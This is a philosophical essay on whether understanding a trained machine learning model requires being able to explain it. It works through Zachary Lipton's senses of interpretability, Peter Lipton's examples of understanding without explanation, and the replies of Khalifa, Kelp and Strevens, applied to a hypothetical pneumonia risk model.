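# Whether understanding a machine learning model requires being able to explain it

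## What it means to understand a model and what it means to explain it

Interpretability is machine learning research that tries to make trained models understandable to people. Much of it produces explanations, on the natural assumption that people understand a thing if, and only if, they have an explanation of it. But a person can seem to understand a model without being able to explain it. An engineer may predict what a model will do, repair it when it fails and recognise its typical mistakes at a glance, yet be unable to tell a colleague how it works. Philosophers of science disagree about whether that engineer understands the model, and they had much the same argument over cases like the motion of the planets.

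A trained model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that it acquired from data. In an older, rule-based program, the programmer writes the rules that determine every prediction, whereas in machine learning the programmer specifies only how the program learns (Beisbart and Räz 2022, *Philosophy of science at sea*). Many of the most successful models are deep neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple units. Each unit combines the numbers it receives according to its weights and passes the result to the next layer. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares such networks to things that people grow rather than build.

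Anyone who has a model's file can read every weight in it, but this helps very little in understanding the model. Beisbart and Räz point out that a scientist who knows all the parameters still does not understand the dynamics of the network, because so many units interact that she cannot easily match their activity to features that people recognise in the data, such as the edge of an object in a photograph. The number of calculations is a second obstacle. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a computation "epistemically opaque" when it contains too many relevant steps for a human to follow in reasonable time, and deep networks fit that description both while they train and while they run.

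A person might want to understand one output (why did the model give this patient a low risk score?) or the model as a whole. She might also want to understand what the data describe, such as the disease itself, but that is a separate problem that depends on how well the model matches the disease.

### Zachary Lipton and the meanings of "interpretable"

The philosopher of science Peter Lipton argued that a person can understand something without having an explanation to give. The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton (2016) objected in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers repeatedly called models interpretable without saying what the word meant. He distinguished its meanings, starting with a broad division between transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanations, which people produce afterward to convey what else can be learned from the model.

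Lipton looked for transparency at three levels. *Simulatability* applies to the entire model and means that a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. More loosely, it is the degree to which a person can predict a model's output by any method. *Decomposability* applies to the model's parts and means that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive interpretation. For example, one node in a decision tree might represent all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. *Algorithmic transparency* applies to the learning procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, converges to a unique solution. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody could guarantee in advance that training a deep network would work on a new problem.

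Lipton disputed the common opinion that linear models and decision trees are interpretable and neural networks are not. A deep enough tree, or a weighted sum over enough inputs, can be harder to take in than a compact neural network. Even weights that look readable can mislead. In one of his examples, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also record old age, infancy or a weakened immune system.

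Post-hoc explanations include verbal accounts, pictures of what a network has learned, and comparisons with similar cases (the model labels this tumour malignant because it resembles these others). They can be useful without revealing how the model works. Lipton thought that humans are interpretable only in this way, since people may make decisions by one process and explain them by another. He also warned that these explanations can mislead. In one system he described, a second model produced verbal explanations of an agent's strategy. It was trained to match explanations that human players had given, so its output could sound plausible but misdescribe the agent's decisions.

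The essay predates much of the work in mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by the internal computations that produce it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) still describes the approach as relatively new and traces its beginnings to research on vision models. Mechanistic interpretability falls on both sides of Lipton's division, which he never claimed was absolute, because researchers study a finished model but ask how it works.

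Simulatability is a poor proxy for understanding, even if it is clearly defined. A clerk could work through a small network's arithmetic by hand and have no idea why the answer came out as it did. An experienced user might predict the answer without doing any of the arithmetic. To describe what the clerk lacks, we need the more precise vocabulary that philosophers use for understanding.

### Three kinds of understanding

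English speakers say that a person understands *that* something is so, understands *why* it is so, or understands a thing. *Understanding* (Grimm, 2009) gives the example of a woman who understands that her class starts in an hour, understands why the coffee spilled, and understands the New York City subway system.

Lipton retells a machine learning example from Caruana and colleagues, in which a model trained to predict whether pneumonia patients would die assigned a lower risk to those who also had asthma. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because they had received more aggressive treatment. Using the model to decide who needs urgent care would therefore have steered patients with asthma away from the treatment that had protected them.

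A doctor who notices that the model gives patients with asthma a lower score has *understanding-that*, which is hardly more than knowing that it does so. She has *understanding-why* once she sees why the score is lower, by connecting it with the treatment those patients received and with what the model learned from their records. *Objectual understanding* is understanding of a whole subject or, as Grimm suggests, of a system whose parts depend on one another. The doctor would have objectual understanding of the pneumonia model if she understood how the entries in a patient's record combine to raise or lower the score, which patients the model will misjudge, and what would happen to its accuracy if the hospital changed its treatments.

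Grimm argues that understanding why something happened takes more than knowing its cause. If a reliable witness tells you that the coffee spilled because a woman's knee jostled the table, you know the cause. But you might be unable to say whether a harder knock would also have spilled it, or whether it would have spilled with no knock at all, and people expect someone who understands why the coffee spilled to be able to answer questions like these. Similarly, if a colleague tells the doctor only that "it's the asthma entry", she has been told the true cause of the score but may have no idea what the score would have been without that entry.

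The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes a disagreement about how much a person must know, beyond the cause, to understand why something happened. Bradford Skow holds that someone can know that litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid and still not understand why it turned red, since she has no idea how acid does that. Grimm answers that a standard this high would rule out most everyday understanding, because people chopping onions understand why their eyes are watering even if they don't know the chemistry. A sensible compromise, close to one the encyclopedia also reports, is that the person chopping onions does understand, but only a little. Understanding comes in degrees, so the question about trained models is partly how much of it a person can have before she needs an explanation.

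Whether understanding requires explanation may also depend on the kind of understanding. On almost anyone's account, understanding-why requires explanatory information. Objectual understanding might not, and Beisbart and Räz cite philosophers who think a person can understand a domain of things with no explanation at all. This matters because Beisbart and Räz also suggest that interpretability researchers are seeking objectual understanding, since people ask many questions about a model besides "why?".

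### Explanation and explaining

The word "explanation" is also ambiguous. Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, imagines a neuroscience teacher, Jon, who teaches about the action potential, the electrical pulse of a nerve cell. "Jon explains the action potential" describes something Jon does, whereas "The flow of sodium and potassium ions across the membrane explains the action potential" describes no act and could be true even if no one had ever discovered it. Combining the two, as in "Jon and the ions explain the action potential", produces nonsense. People also say that a text or an equation explains something and, less naturally, that an idea in Jon's head does.

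An *explanation* is the content that answers a why-question or a how-question. For the pneumonia model, the explanation is that it learned from records in which patients with asthma received more treatment and died less often. *Explaining* is the act of giving that content to someone, including oneself. This distinction matters for the question about models because a person could conceivably have an explanation and still be very bad at explaining.

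Some philosophers dispute that the content of an explanation comes before the act of explaining. Achinstein, in *The Nature of Explanation*, starts from the act and treats the explanation as its product. Potochnik, in *Scientific Explanation*, goes further and argues that the audience helps to determine which facts explain. For example, vampire bats that have fed well regurgitate blood for companions that have not. A biologist interested in natural selection wants to hear how sharing benefits the bat, which gets help later when it is hungry, while one interested in inheritance wants to hear whether sharing spreads through genes or through learning. On Potochnik's view, neither answer explains the sharing to the biologist who wanted the other, though both describe real causes of it. Craver regards the act and the audience as "downstream" of the question of what explains what.

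If Potochnik is right, whether a correct explanation of a model exists depends on whom the explanation is for. A developer and a patient might need different information about the same low score. But Potochnik too requires an explanation to represent what is really responsible for the phenomenon, so the audience can determine which true facts about a model an explanation includes but cannot make a false account correct.

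A person's understanding is *articulable* if she can put it into words or symbols herself, and *communicable* if it can reach someone else by any means. Workers who sort newly hatched chicks by sex, a stock example in philosophy, know which are female but cannot say how they know. This is tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do but cannot put into words. Tacit knowledge may still be communicable. Craver mentions in passing that a teacher can demonstrate diffusion by putting dye at the bottom of a beaker. Similarly, an engineer could let a colleague change a model's inputs one at a time, without saying anything. One person's inability to articulate what she understands also does not show that it cannot be put into words. Michael Strevens (2013) observes in *No Understanding without Explanation* that she may simply be the wrong person to do it.

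### Four requirements

The question of whether understanding a model requires being able to explain it combines four requirements: that a correct explanation exists, that the person grasps it, that she can state it, and that others can take it in. An explanation is correct if its claims about what produces the behaviour are true, allowing for simplifications that make no difference. Grasping is the mental relation to an explanation that turns merely having it into understanding. Strevens calls the nature of this relation perhaps the deepest question in all philosophy, and he does not try to answer it.

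An explanation can exist without anyone understanding it. A newly trained network already contains something that produces its behaviour, whether or not anyone ever looks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), following Ayonrinde and Jaburi, treats the representations and mechanisms inside networks as implicit explanations of what they do. According to Beisbart and Räz, Erasmus and colleagues argue that a network is a causal system, so its chain of causes explains its output, however hard that explanation may be to understand. Beisbart and Räz doubt that explanations are so easy to obtain, given how hard computer scientists work to find them. Even someone who has an explanation may not understand it. Strevens imagines someone who knows Newton's laws and has it on good authority that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but cannot see how.

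A person can grasp an explanation that she cannot state. A technician might work for a year with a model that labels photographs and find the group of units that makes it mistake buoys for swimmers. When she switches those units off, the mistake stops. She can tell whether the mistake will happen again on a new photograph and what change to the picture would prevent it, but she can't say how the units cause it. Strevens's account leaves room for her to have grasped a correct explanation that she can't articulate. Peter Lipton would say that what she has isn't an explanation. A less contested case is a researcher who worked out a model's mechanism last year and has since had a stroke that left her unable to speak or write. She may still be able to follow every step of the mechanism in her head.

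*A person can state an explanation that her audience cannot understand.* Craver's Jon might give a faultless lecture on the action potential and still baffle students who lack the background. A correct account of a credit model in terms of linear algebra would likewise baffle most loan applicants. Some philosophers think this is true of understanding in general. Myles Burnyeat, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that speakers do not pass on understanding in the way that they pass on knowledge, such as the time of the next train. Others point out that if you ask why I'm late and I answer "traffic", you understand at once, because you already have the concepts you need. So meeting a requirement to make others understand depends on the hearer at least as much as on the speaker.

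The four are not cumulative stages, so reaching one does not prove that a person has reached the earlier ones. A student can recite a correct explanation that she does not grasp. Jon could tell his class that black holes inside the cell produce the action potential, and the students could follow him and repeat it in the exam. A fluent explanation and a satisfied audience are therefore weak evidence that anyone understands, which is a problem for a field that often has little other evidence.

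Strevens holds that understanding why something is the case requires a correct explanation and a grasp of it, and nothing more. A stricter view also requires the person to be able to state the explanation. Peter Lipton thought that an explanation must be something a person can make explicit, and he concluded that people can sometimes understand without having one.

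## Peter Lipton's argument that understanding can exist without explanation

Peter Lipton made his argument in "Understanding without Explanation", an essay published in 2009, after his death, in *Scientific Understanding*, a collection edited by Henk de Regt, Sabina Leonelli and Kai Eigner. In her review of the collection, Elgin (2010) remarked that philosophers of science had said surprisingly little about what understanding is, even though many think it is a central aim of science.

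Lipton thought that an explanation has to be communicable, in the sense that anyone who has one could give it, if only to herself, but he did not require this of understanding. His argument depends on this difference, because if understanding also had to be communicable, nobody could understand more than she could explain.

### The premises

Lipton limited his argument to understanding why something is so. He was sympathetic to a broader notion that includes understanding how to do things, but he wanted to show that understanding can exist without explanation even in the narrower sense. This makes his task harder, because he can't use the example of someone who rides a bicycle well but knows no physics.

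Lipton's first premise is that understanding consists of the cognitive benefits an explanation brings, not the explanation itself. He lists four of these benefits, all kinds of knowledge: knowledge of causes, of necessity, of possibility, and of unification, or how different phenomena fit together. Suppose a fuse blows and an electrician tells you that the kettle and the heater together drew more current than the fuse could carry. You now know the cause. You also know that the fuse had to blow once both were on, that it might have survived if you had boiled the kettle later, and that the same thing happened last winter with the toaster. In Lipton's view, your understanding consists of knowledge like this, and the electrician's explanation was one way of getting it.

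In *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, Khalifa states the premise more precisely. If knowing some fact *b* amounts to understanding why *p* is the case, then *p* has a correct explanation, and anyone who knew that explanation would also know *b*. Such an explanation must exist, but the person who understands why *p* is the case need not know it. The explanation must be correct because a conspiracy theory can explain almost anything without giving any understanding of it.

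Lipton's second premise is that explanations are explicit, although understanding can be tacit. His third premise is that some people have at least one of the benefits without being able to give an explanation. These people therefore understand something without an explanation. Lipton needs only one genuine case to prove his point, and he offers several.

The people in Lipton's examples lack explanations for different reasons. Some know the cause of a phenomenon but can't put it into words. Others can state everything they know, but it doesn't explain the phenomenon. Only the first kind of example tests whether understanding requires being able to explain, so it matters most for trained models.

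### Lipton's examples

Lipton's best-known case concerns retrograde motion. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars from night to night, but about every two years it appears to move backward for some weeks. This happens because Earth moves around the Sun faster than Mars and overtakes it, much as a slower car seems to slide backward when you pass it. Lipton describes someone who never properly understood why this happens until she saw it in a planetarium. An orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, could have shown her the same thing. She watches Earth catch up with Mars and pass it, and sees why Mars appears to reverse. She may still be unable to formulate an explanation of what she has seen, but Lipton insists that her understanding is real, because she has gained knowledge of a cause.

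People can gain such knowledge by handling things as well as by looking at them. A scientist who becomes expert at using a complicated machine learns a lot of causal information about it, some of which she may be unable to put into words. Of Lipton's examples, this scientist is the most like an engineer working with a trained model.

Lipton uses Galileo's argument about falling bodies to illustrate knowledge of necessity. If heavier things fell faster, as Aristotle's followers believed, a 5 kg weight tied to a 10 kg weight should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the 10 kg weight alone. But the pair weighs 15 kg, so it should also fall faster. It can't do both, so the acceleration of a falling body doesn't depend on its mass.

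Someone who follows Galileo's argument knows that its conclusion *must* be true. Lipton denies that she has an explanation of it, because she has seen only that the alternative leads to a contradiction, and not why mass makes no difference. Newton's physics does explain this. Gravity pulls a body of mass *m* with a force *mg*, where *g* is the same for every body at a given place, and a force *F* gives that body an acceleration of *F/m*. The mass cancels, so every body there accelerates at *g*. Lipton was inclined to think that many mathematical proofs, like Galileo's argument, show by contradiction that a theorem is true without explaining why.

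Lipton's example of a fixed boxing match involves a *merely potential explanation*, an account that could have explained an event but doesn't. Baker is much the better boxer, but he has arranged to lose to Able in the tenth round. In the fifth, Able floors him with a lucky uppercut and wins. The arrangement didn't cause Able's victory, so it doesn't explain it. Yet Lipton thinks that knowing about the arrangement helps us understand why Able won, because we know that he would have won anyway. Lipton discusses the case under possibility because the arrangement is only a possible cause, although it shows that Able's victory was in a sense necessary.

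The remaining benefit is unification. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, held that physicists learn much of their subject from exemplars, which are standard problems with their solutions, such as those about the inclined plane and the conical pendulum. A student who has worked through enough of them begins to see new problems as similar to old ones and to guess what a solution will look like, without having a rule that defines the similarity. Lipton concludes that the student knows how different phenomena fit together, and that she learned this by analogy rather than by explanation.

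### What Lipton excludes, and how he answers objections

Lipton did not count the "aha" feeling as understanding, and people can have that feeling about theories that are completely wrong. Tacit knowledge of causes does not always qualify either. A toddler knows that pressing a switch turns on the light but hardly understands why it comes on. Höhl writes in her book *Scientific Understanding* (2024) that Lipton was interested in the contrast between someone who merely knows that a phenomenon occurs and someone with a deep and subtle appreciation of its causes.

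One objection is that the woman in the planetarium can say something about what she saw, even if it is only "we go past it". Lipton accepts this. He would credit her with an explanation, but would hold that she understands more than it covers, and that the rest is still understanding without explanation.

One could also resist Lipton by widening "explanation" to cover the orrery itself, or whatever the viewer has in her head after watching it. It would then be true that nobody understands without an explanation, but only because anything that produced understanding would count as one. Lipton distinguishes understanding from explanation to allow for the possibility that people can come to understand something without an explanation.

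Lipton's notion of understanding is already narrow, though others might prefer to restrict it further, to people who can explain. It covers only understanding-why, and he writes, in a passage Khalifa quotes, that it "lets explanations set the standard for what kind of knowledge counts as understanding". If knowing the cause makes you understand the blown fuse, the same sort of knowledge should make the viewer understand retrograde motion, however she acquired it.

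### Do the premises hold?

Höhl doubts that anyone can learn from an orrery without an explanation. The viewer has to recognise the balls as planets and not, say, as electrons around a nucleus, and she has to work out which movement causes which appearance. Höhl argues that if she manages this, she has a causal explanation in mind, and if she doesn't, she has understood nothing. Victor Gijsbers, whom Höhl quotes, observes that seeing a planet go backward can't be enough, because anyone can see that in the night sky. The viewer has to grasp that Earth's shorter orbital period matters. Gijsbers thinks that once she grasps this, she has an explanation, even if she lacks the vocabulary to express it. Strevens answers the orrery, Galileo and boxing cases similarly.

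Lipton could agree with most of this, since nobody disputes that the viewer must grasp what makes Mars appear to reverse. The disagreement is about whether what she has grasped counts as an explanation if she can't state it. The orrery is therefore good evidence that people can understand something they can't put into words, which Gijsbers also accepts, but weaker evidence that they can understand something without having an explanation of it.

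Höhl's more serious objection is that if a person can't make any of her understanding explicit, neither she nor anyone else can check that she has it. Höhl imagines two scientists, Amy and Bob, who get equally good signals from the same laser system. Amy clearly understands the laser better. She can say that the mirrors must be in a certain position because the light beams are then in phase and amplify one another, while Bob can say only that he tried many other positions and the signal was worse.

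But Bob is a poor match for Lipton's expert because he lacks Amy's knowledge altogether, rather than having it in a form he can't express. A better match would be someone who couldn't talk about phase but could tell, before touching anything, whether the signal would get stronger or weaker if a particular mirror slipped. Her colleagues could test her on dozens of such changes, and she would only have to answer "stronger" or "weaker". So people can check tacit understanding to some extent, although she might score well because she has an excellent memory rather than because she knows the causes.

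Galileo's argument seems to be the weakest of Lipton's cases. A student can follow every step and still sensibly ask why heavier things don't fall faster. Deducing that something is true often leaves people with no idea why it is true. Khalifa illustrates this with a sound argument that explains nothing: either parity is conserved in strong interactions or unicorns exist, there are no unicorns, and therefore parity is conserved. Galileo did much better than this, because he found what was wrong with the rival view. Khalifa suggests that the main benefit of Galileo's argument is this "critical information", which he defines as a true belief that some potential explanation is incorrect. Khalifa also cites several philosophers who doubt that Galileo derived a genuine contradiction. If they are right, Galileo's readers don't even gain knowledge of necessity.

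Höhl thinks that Galileo's argument does contain an explanation, though a logical rather than a causal one: acceleration must be independent of mass because the alternative is impossible. She counts anything that gives reasons for a feature of a phenomenon as an explanation of it. But a reason to believe something may not be a reason why it is so. For example, a falling barometer is a good reason to believe that a storm is coming, but it doesn't explain the storm.

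Höhl points out that Kuhn's exemplars don't work in isolation. Physicists also share theories, values and commitments, some of which help determine what they will accept as an explanation, and Kuhn wrote that students learn words and nature together. A student who sees that a new problem resembles the pendulum already has an explanation of the pendulum, but she might be unable to say what the resemblance is. Lipton's claim concerns the resemblance, so he can accept that she has explanations of pendulums.

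### Khalifa's reply: explanation as the ideal

Khalifa grants that the people in Lipton's examples understand something without an explanation. But he argues that explanation is still the ideal of understanding, so we should judge every other route to understanding by how close it comes to providing what a good and correct explanation would. He calls this position explanatory idealism. Just as a morally ideal person is moral by definition, anyone who knows a correct explanation has some understanding by definition. Someone who has watched an orrery or operated a machine may or may not have any.

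Khalifa adds a bolder claim, the Superior Explanation Thesis. It says that whenever someone understands something without an explanation, some correct and reasonably good explanation would give her all of that understanding and more. For example, a fan who knows about both Baker's arrangement and the uppercut understands Able's victory better than one who knows only about the arrangement. With exemplars, the explanation adds a general pattern. A medical student who senses that two diseases are alike understands more once she learns that in both, a bacterium or virus gets into a cell by some pathway and disrupts it, so that the cell can no longer do its job.

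Khalifa poses a dilemma about tacit knowledge. Dan has learned that flipping a switch starts and stops an oscillator, but he has no words for the switch or the oscillator. Emily knows the same thing and can say it in English. Fred, who can't speak, also knows it and says it in sign language. Fred has plainly given an explanation, so explanations don't require speech. If Dan flips the switch to show an audience how it works, and they know what he means, Khalifa can't see why this should be so different from Fred's signing. Dan may therefore have an explanation too. If he doesn't, Emily and Fred must know something he doesn't, namely which symbols stand for which causes. Khalifa calls this semantic knowledge and thinks it is part of understanding. He says that when students complain that their grades reflect only how they wrote about the material, not how deeply they understand it, their complaints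 are often unconvincing.

But semantic knowledge seems to be more about language than about oscillators. Emily wouldn't understand the oscillator any better if she learned to describe it in French. Putting her thoughts into words might help her notice a mistake, but the words would then be a way to improve her understanding rather than part of it. Dan's case is also unusually easy, because he knows about a single cause with a single effect and can demonstrate it in a second. If a machine had forty settings that all affected one another, an expert would have much more trouble acting out what she knew.

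Explanatory idealism is a mild criticism of Lipton, and Khalifa presents it as consistent with Lipton's position. Philosophers still debate it. Wang's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding without Explanation*, defends Lipton against Khalifa and treats tacit understanding as the representative case.

The Superior Explanation Thesis seems harder to defend for trained models than for planets or boxers. Khalifa says a reasonably good explanation can't be "superhumanly demanding". For a network with billions of weights, there may be no explanation that meets this condition and also covers everything an experienced user can anticipate. Khalifa notes that one could accept Lipton's first premise and still hold that some tacit understanding has no explanatory counterpart, because the correct explanation is unknowable. He doesn't hold this view, but it may be right for very large networks.

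### Kelp's reply: philosophers ask too much

Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, draws a different lesson from Lipton. He concludes that most accounts *over-intellectualise* understanding, making it more highbrow than it is. This applies to any account that equates understanding with knowledge of correct explanations. Kelp thinks it also applies to de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory of it whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. A reader of Galileo's argument has no theory of falling bodies. At most, she has learned a constraint that any such theory must satisfy. If she nevertheless understands why acceleration is independent of mass, requiring a theory is as much a mistake as requiring an explanation.

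Kelp rejects Khalifa's ideal as well. He imagines a student who learns the correct explanation of how falling bodies accelerate. Later she hears Aristotle's explanation, finds it just as plausible, and can't decide between them. Then she reads Galileo and can dismiss Aristotle's explanation. Kelp thinks she now understands the matter better than she did at the beginning, even though the correct explanation she knows hasn't changed. The same could happen to someone who started with the best and most complete explanation, so knowing an explanation can't be the ideal. Khalifa would object that the student didn't know the explanation until she could rule out its rivals. Kelp answers that people often learn explanations from teachers without knowing how to rule out the rivals.

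In Kelp's own account, a person would understand a phenomenon perfectly if she knew everything about it and her knowledge were fully connected, meaning that she believed each thing on the basis of the facts that support or explain it. Connection matters because someone who heard four facts about a chemical reaction from four people in four languages, and never put them together, would know a good deal about the reaction but understand very little of it. The closer someone comes to the ideal, the better she understands the phenomenon. People can truthfully say that she "understands" it, without qualification, when she knows enough to perform the task relevant in that context.

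Kelp rests his charge of over-intellectualising mainly on Galileo's argument, but it is doubtful that the argument's reader understands *why*. He admits in a footnote that he could accept that understanding requires an explanation, provided that other knowledge can improve that understanding. His suggestion that the knowledge needed for understanding depends on the task is more useful for the question about models. Knowledge that may be enough for a doctor to understand a model when deciding whether to overrule one risk score would not be enough for an inspector deciding whether to approve the model for every hospital in the country.

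### An orrery for a trained model

Suppose a hospital gives a nurse a screen showing the risk score that the pneumonia model assigns to an imaginary patient, with a slider for each entry in the patient's record. She moves the sliders, first one at a time and then in combination, and watches the score change. She finds that greater age raises the score steeply when blood pressure is low but hardly at all when it is normal, and that adding asthma lowers the score for nearly everyone. After a few months she can look at a record she has never seen, roughly predict its score, and identify the entry that affects it most. When a colleague asks how she does it, she says you get a feel for it.

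The entries cause the score, and the nurse learned their effects by changing them herself, so she has knowledge of causes in the ordinary sense. She can say what the score would have been if the patient had been ten years older or had not had asthma. By Lipton's first premise, she understands to some degree why the model gives a patient a low score. She can't give an explanation that captures all of this, so by his second premise she understands more than she has an explanation for. Khalifa would reply that she would understand still more if she could provide a commentary as she moved the sliders. She could probably give part of one ("asthma brings it down"), but she, and perhaps anyone else, might be unable to explain how dozens of entries interact.

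Someone looking at an orrery can see what produces retrograde motion, because the machine has parts for Earth and Mars that move as the planets do. The nurse's screen shows her only what goes into the model and what comes out. She knows that asthma lowers the score, but she doesn't know what the network does with that entry, or that patients with asthma in the training data survived because they got more treatment. Moving the sliders for another year wouldn't help, because two networks can produce the same scores from the same records by different calculations. She may understand why this patient's score is low without understanding why the model treats asthma as it does.

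The nurse may also have less causal knowledge than she appears to. A colleague who had only memorised a thousand records and their scores might do as well on typical patients. To tell them apart, the hospital could give both of them combinations of entries that neither has tried and ask which single change would lower the score most. The colleague would have to guess, and if the nurse did no better, her feel for the model would be closer to the "aha" feeling than to the understanding Lipton had in mind.

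## Strevens's reply that grasping an explanation does not require stating it

Strevens agrees with Peter Lipton that the woman in the planetarium understands why Mars appears to move backward, even if she can't say why. But he thinks she has an explanation. In his 2013 paper he defends what he calls the *simple view*, that a person understands a phenomenon if and only if she grasps a correct scientific explanation of it. Like Lipton's argument, the simple view is about understanding-why. On this view, a person can grasp an explanation without putting it into words.

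### What it takes to grasp an explanation

Strevens treats an explanation as a set of propositions with a certain structure. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and its French translation express the same one. Philosophers disagree about that structure. Carl Hempel thought an explanation is an argument that deduces the phenomenon from laws of nature, while others think of it as a table of statistics or a diagram of causes. Strevens doesn't need to choose, because one could rewrite any of these as a set of propositions.

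To grasp an explanation, a person must grasp that the facts in it hold and that they fit together in the right structure. For the blown fuse, she has to grasp that the kettle and the heater were both on, that together they drew more current than the fuse could carry, and that a fuse melts when it carries too much. She also has to grasp how these facts combined to break the circuit. Someone who accepted all three as unrelated facts wouldn't understand why the fuse blew.

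Strevens admits that grasping a fact is a kind of understanding, which might make this account seem circular. But he says it is understanding-that rather than understanding-why. You can be vividly aware that the cat is on the mat without knowing how it got there.

Grasping a fact also takes more than knowing it. Someone might know that water is H2O but think of "H2O" as just a name for some molecule. She can't use this knowledge to understand why water behaves as it does, because she has no idea how the hydrogen and oxygen atoms are related.

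The same is true of whole explanations. Strevens describes a woman who knows Newton's laws and takes a physicist's word that they entail Kepler's. On Hempel's account, she knows everything in the explanation, including that the conclusion follows from the premises. But she may have only a dim idea of what Newton's second law means, or be unable to follow the deduction. In either case, Strevens thinks, she doesn't understand why Kepler's laws hold.

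Kepler's second law illustrates what she is missing. Under this law, a line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Gravity pulls the planet straight toward the Sun, so it can't change the planet's angular momentum, *L* = *mr*²*ω*, where *m* is the planet's mass, *r* is its distance from the Sun and *ω* is the rate at which the line turns. The line sweeps out area at the rate ½*r*²*ω*, which equals *L*/2*m*. Since *L* and *m* don't change, neither does this rate. A person who follows these steps sees why the law holds, whereas the woman who trusts the physicist knows only that it follows somehow.

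Khalifa would describe her differently, because he says that students who memorise an explanation by rote do have some understanding, and would have more if they knew further details. The details the woman lacks may be the intermediate steps, but being told those would not be enough, because she could accept each one on the physicist's authority without seeing why it follows from the one before. At some point she has to follow a step for herself, however much he tells her.

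Strevens doesn't require a person to discover the steps of an explanation herself. It is enough that she can see how the phenomenon follows once she has the explanation. Most people who understand the tides couldn't construct an explanation of them from gravitational physics, because they lack the mathematics or the imagination. Strevens regards the ability to construct an explanation as strong evidence of understanding, but not as a condition of it.

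### The reply to Lipton's examples

Lipton concluded that the woman in the planetarium has no explanation because she can't give one, even to herself. Strevens replies that a person can grasp a proposition without being able to state it. The woman can grasp that Earth overtakes Mars, and that this makes Mars appear to reverse, without being able to put either point into words.

Her silence also doesn't show that the explanation can't be put into words, since an astronomer could state it for her. He could also describe a false account, in which Mars really stops and turns around, and ask which of the two matches what she saw. If she picked the right one at once, but could say no more than "yes, that's it", it would be reasonable to conclude that she had already grasped the explanation and that the astronomer had only given her words for it.

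Strevens replies to Galileo's argument about falling bodies with a dilemma. The argument depends on the physical intuition that tying two weights together with a rope is not the sort of thing that changes how they fall. If this intuition is part of the correct explanation of why acceleration is independent of mass, then someone who follows the argument has implicitly grasped part of that explanation. If it isn't, she has only the impression of understanding. Strevens compares her to young-earth creationists, who believe that a great flood formed the Grand Canyon in about a year. They may find their account illuminating, but they don't understand how the canyon formed.

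The dilemma won't persuade anyone who agrees with Lipton that knowledge of necessity counts as understanding even if it explains nothing. Strevens rules out Lipton's position by adopting the simple view. He also leaves open whether a proof that the alternative is impossible can be a scientific explanation. If it can, Galileo's reader might have a complete explanation.

Strevens is more dismissive of the fixed boxing match. A spectator who knows only that Baker had agreed to lose may think she understands why Able won, but she has the wrong explanation, because a lucky punch decided the fight. Some philosophers hold that backup causes, such as the agreement to lose, belong in correct explanations. Strevens doesn't quite agree, but if they were right, the spectator would have grasped part of a correct explanation, and the simple view would survive.

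### Is this only a dispute about the word "explanation"?

Lipton and Strevens agree that the orrery's viewer understands something she may be unable to say, and they differ mainly over whether to call what she grasps an explanation. Both would give the same answer to an engineer who asked whether her tacit feel for a model could count as understanding.

One could also dispute Strevens's assumption that what the viewer has in her head consists of propositions. It might be more like a moving picture, which an astronomer can describe but which is not itself a set of propositions. This view is harder to dismiss in the case of a person who has learned how forty settings on a machine affect one another, because what she has learned may be impossible to divide into separate facts.

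The disagreement about correctness remains even if we settle on a meaning for "explanation". Strevens holds that tacit understanding must meet the same standard as any other, so what the person grasps has to be right. Suppose another nurse learned to anticipate the pneumonia model's scores by watching them appear for real patients, without moving the sliders. She expects higher scores for older people, but the model ignores age and responds to the number of medicines a patient takes, which usually rises with age. Her predictions are good, but she doesn't understand the scores. Strevens allows that we could say she understands in a narrow, psychological sense, provided her account would explain the scores if it were true. He thinks people almost never use "understand" this way.

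Lipton would agree about this nurse. He identified understanding with knowledge, and she can't know that age raises the score if it doesn't. He and Strevens disagree about people who know a fact that had no part in producing the result. Suppose the hospital's software lowers any high score for a patient under thirty. A 25-year-old gets a low score from the model itself, so the software doesn't change it. A doctor who knows only about the software's rule knows that the score had to be low. As with the boxing match, Lipton would say that she understands something about why it was low, and Strevens would say that she has the wrong explanation. Strevens seems to be right about this case, because the doctor doesn't know that the score would have been the same without the rule.

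The standard of correctness also applies to researchers who can talk fluently about a model. Strevens distinguishes understanding a phenomenon from understanding a *theory*. Someone understands a theory if they can use it to explain things, or at least follow such explanations. Historians of chemistry understand the theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning materials were supposed to release, but the chemists who believed in it did not understand combustion. A researcher could similarly master an elegant but false theory of how a network works and hardly understand the network.

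### Recognition as an account of grasping

Strevens's 2013 paper describes grasping only as a direct mental apprehension. This makes his reply to Lipton look rather easy, because without a fuller account of grasping it is hard to tell whether someone who can't state an explanation has grasped it. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) concedes that "grasp" had been a placeholder and proposes that a person grasps a property to the extent that she can recognise instances of it. He starts with properties because explanations are largely made up of properties and relations between them.

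One of Strevens's examples is a biology student who has to use "effective population". Biologists often model a group of animals as if they mated at random, and correct for non-random mating by using a smaller number than the real population. For instance, if a herd has 10 breeding males and 90 breeding females, a standard formula gives an effective population of 4 × 10 × 90 / 100, or 36. The student has memorised several such formulas and when to use them. She gets the right answers in the exam, but has no idea why she isn't using 100.

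Memorising a definition of effective population wouldn't help the student if she couldn't apply it. People also don't always need a definition. Few dog owners could define a dog, but they can recognise one, and they can understand an explanation of why dogs have such a good sense of smell. On Strevens's account, the student grasps effective population a little because she can work it out in familiar cases, while an expert grasps it much better because she can work it out for groups of animals that no textbook formula covers.

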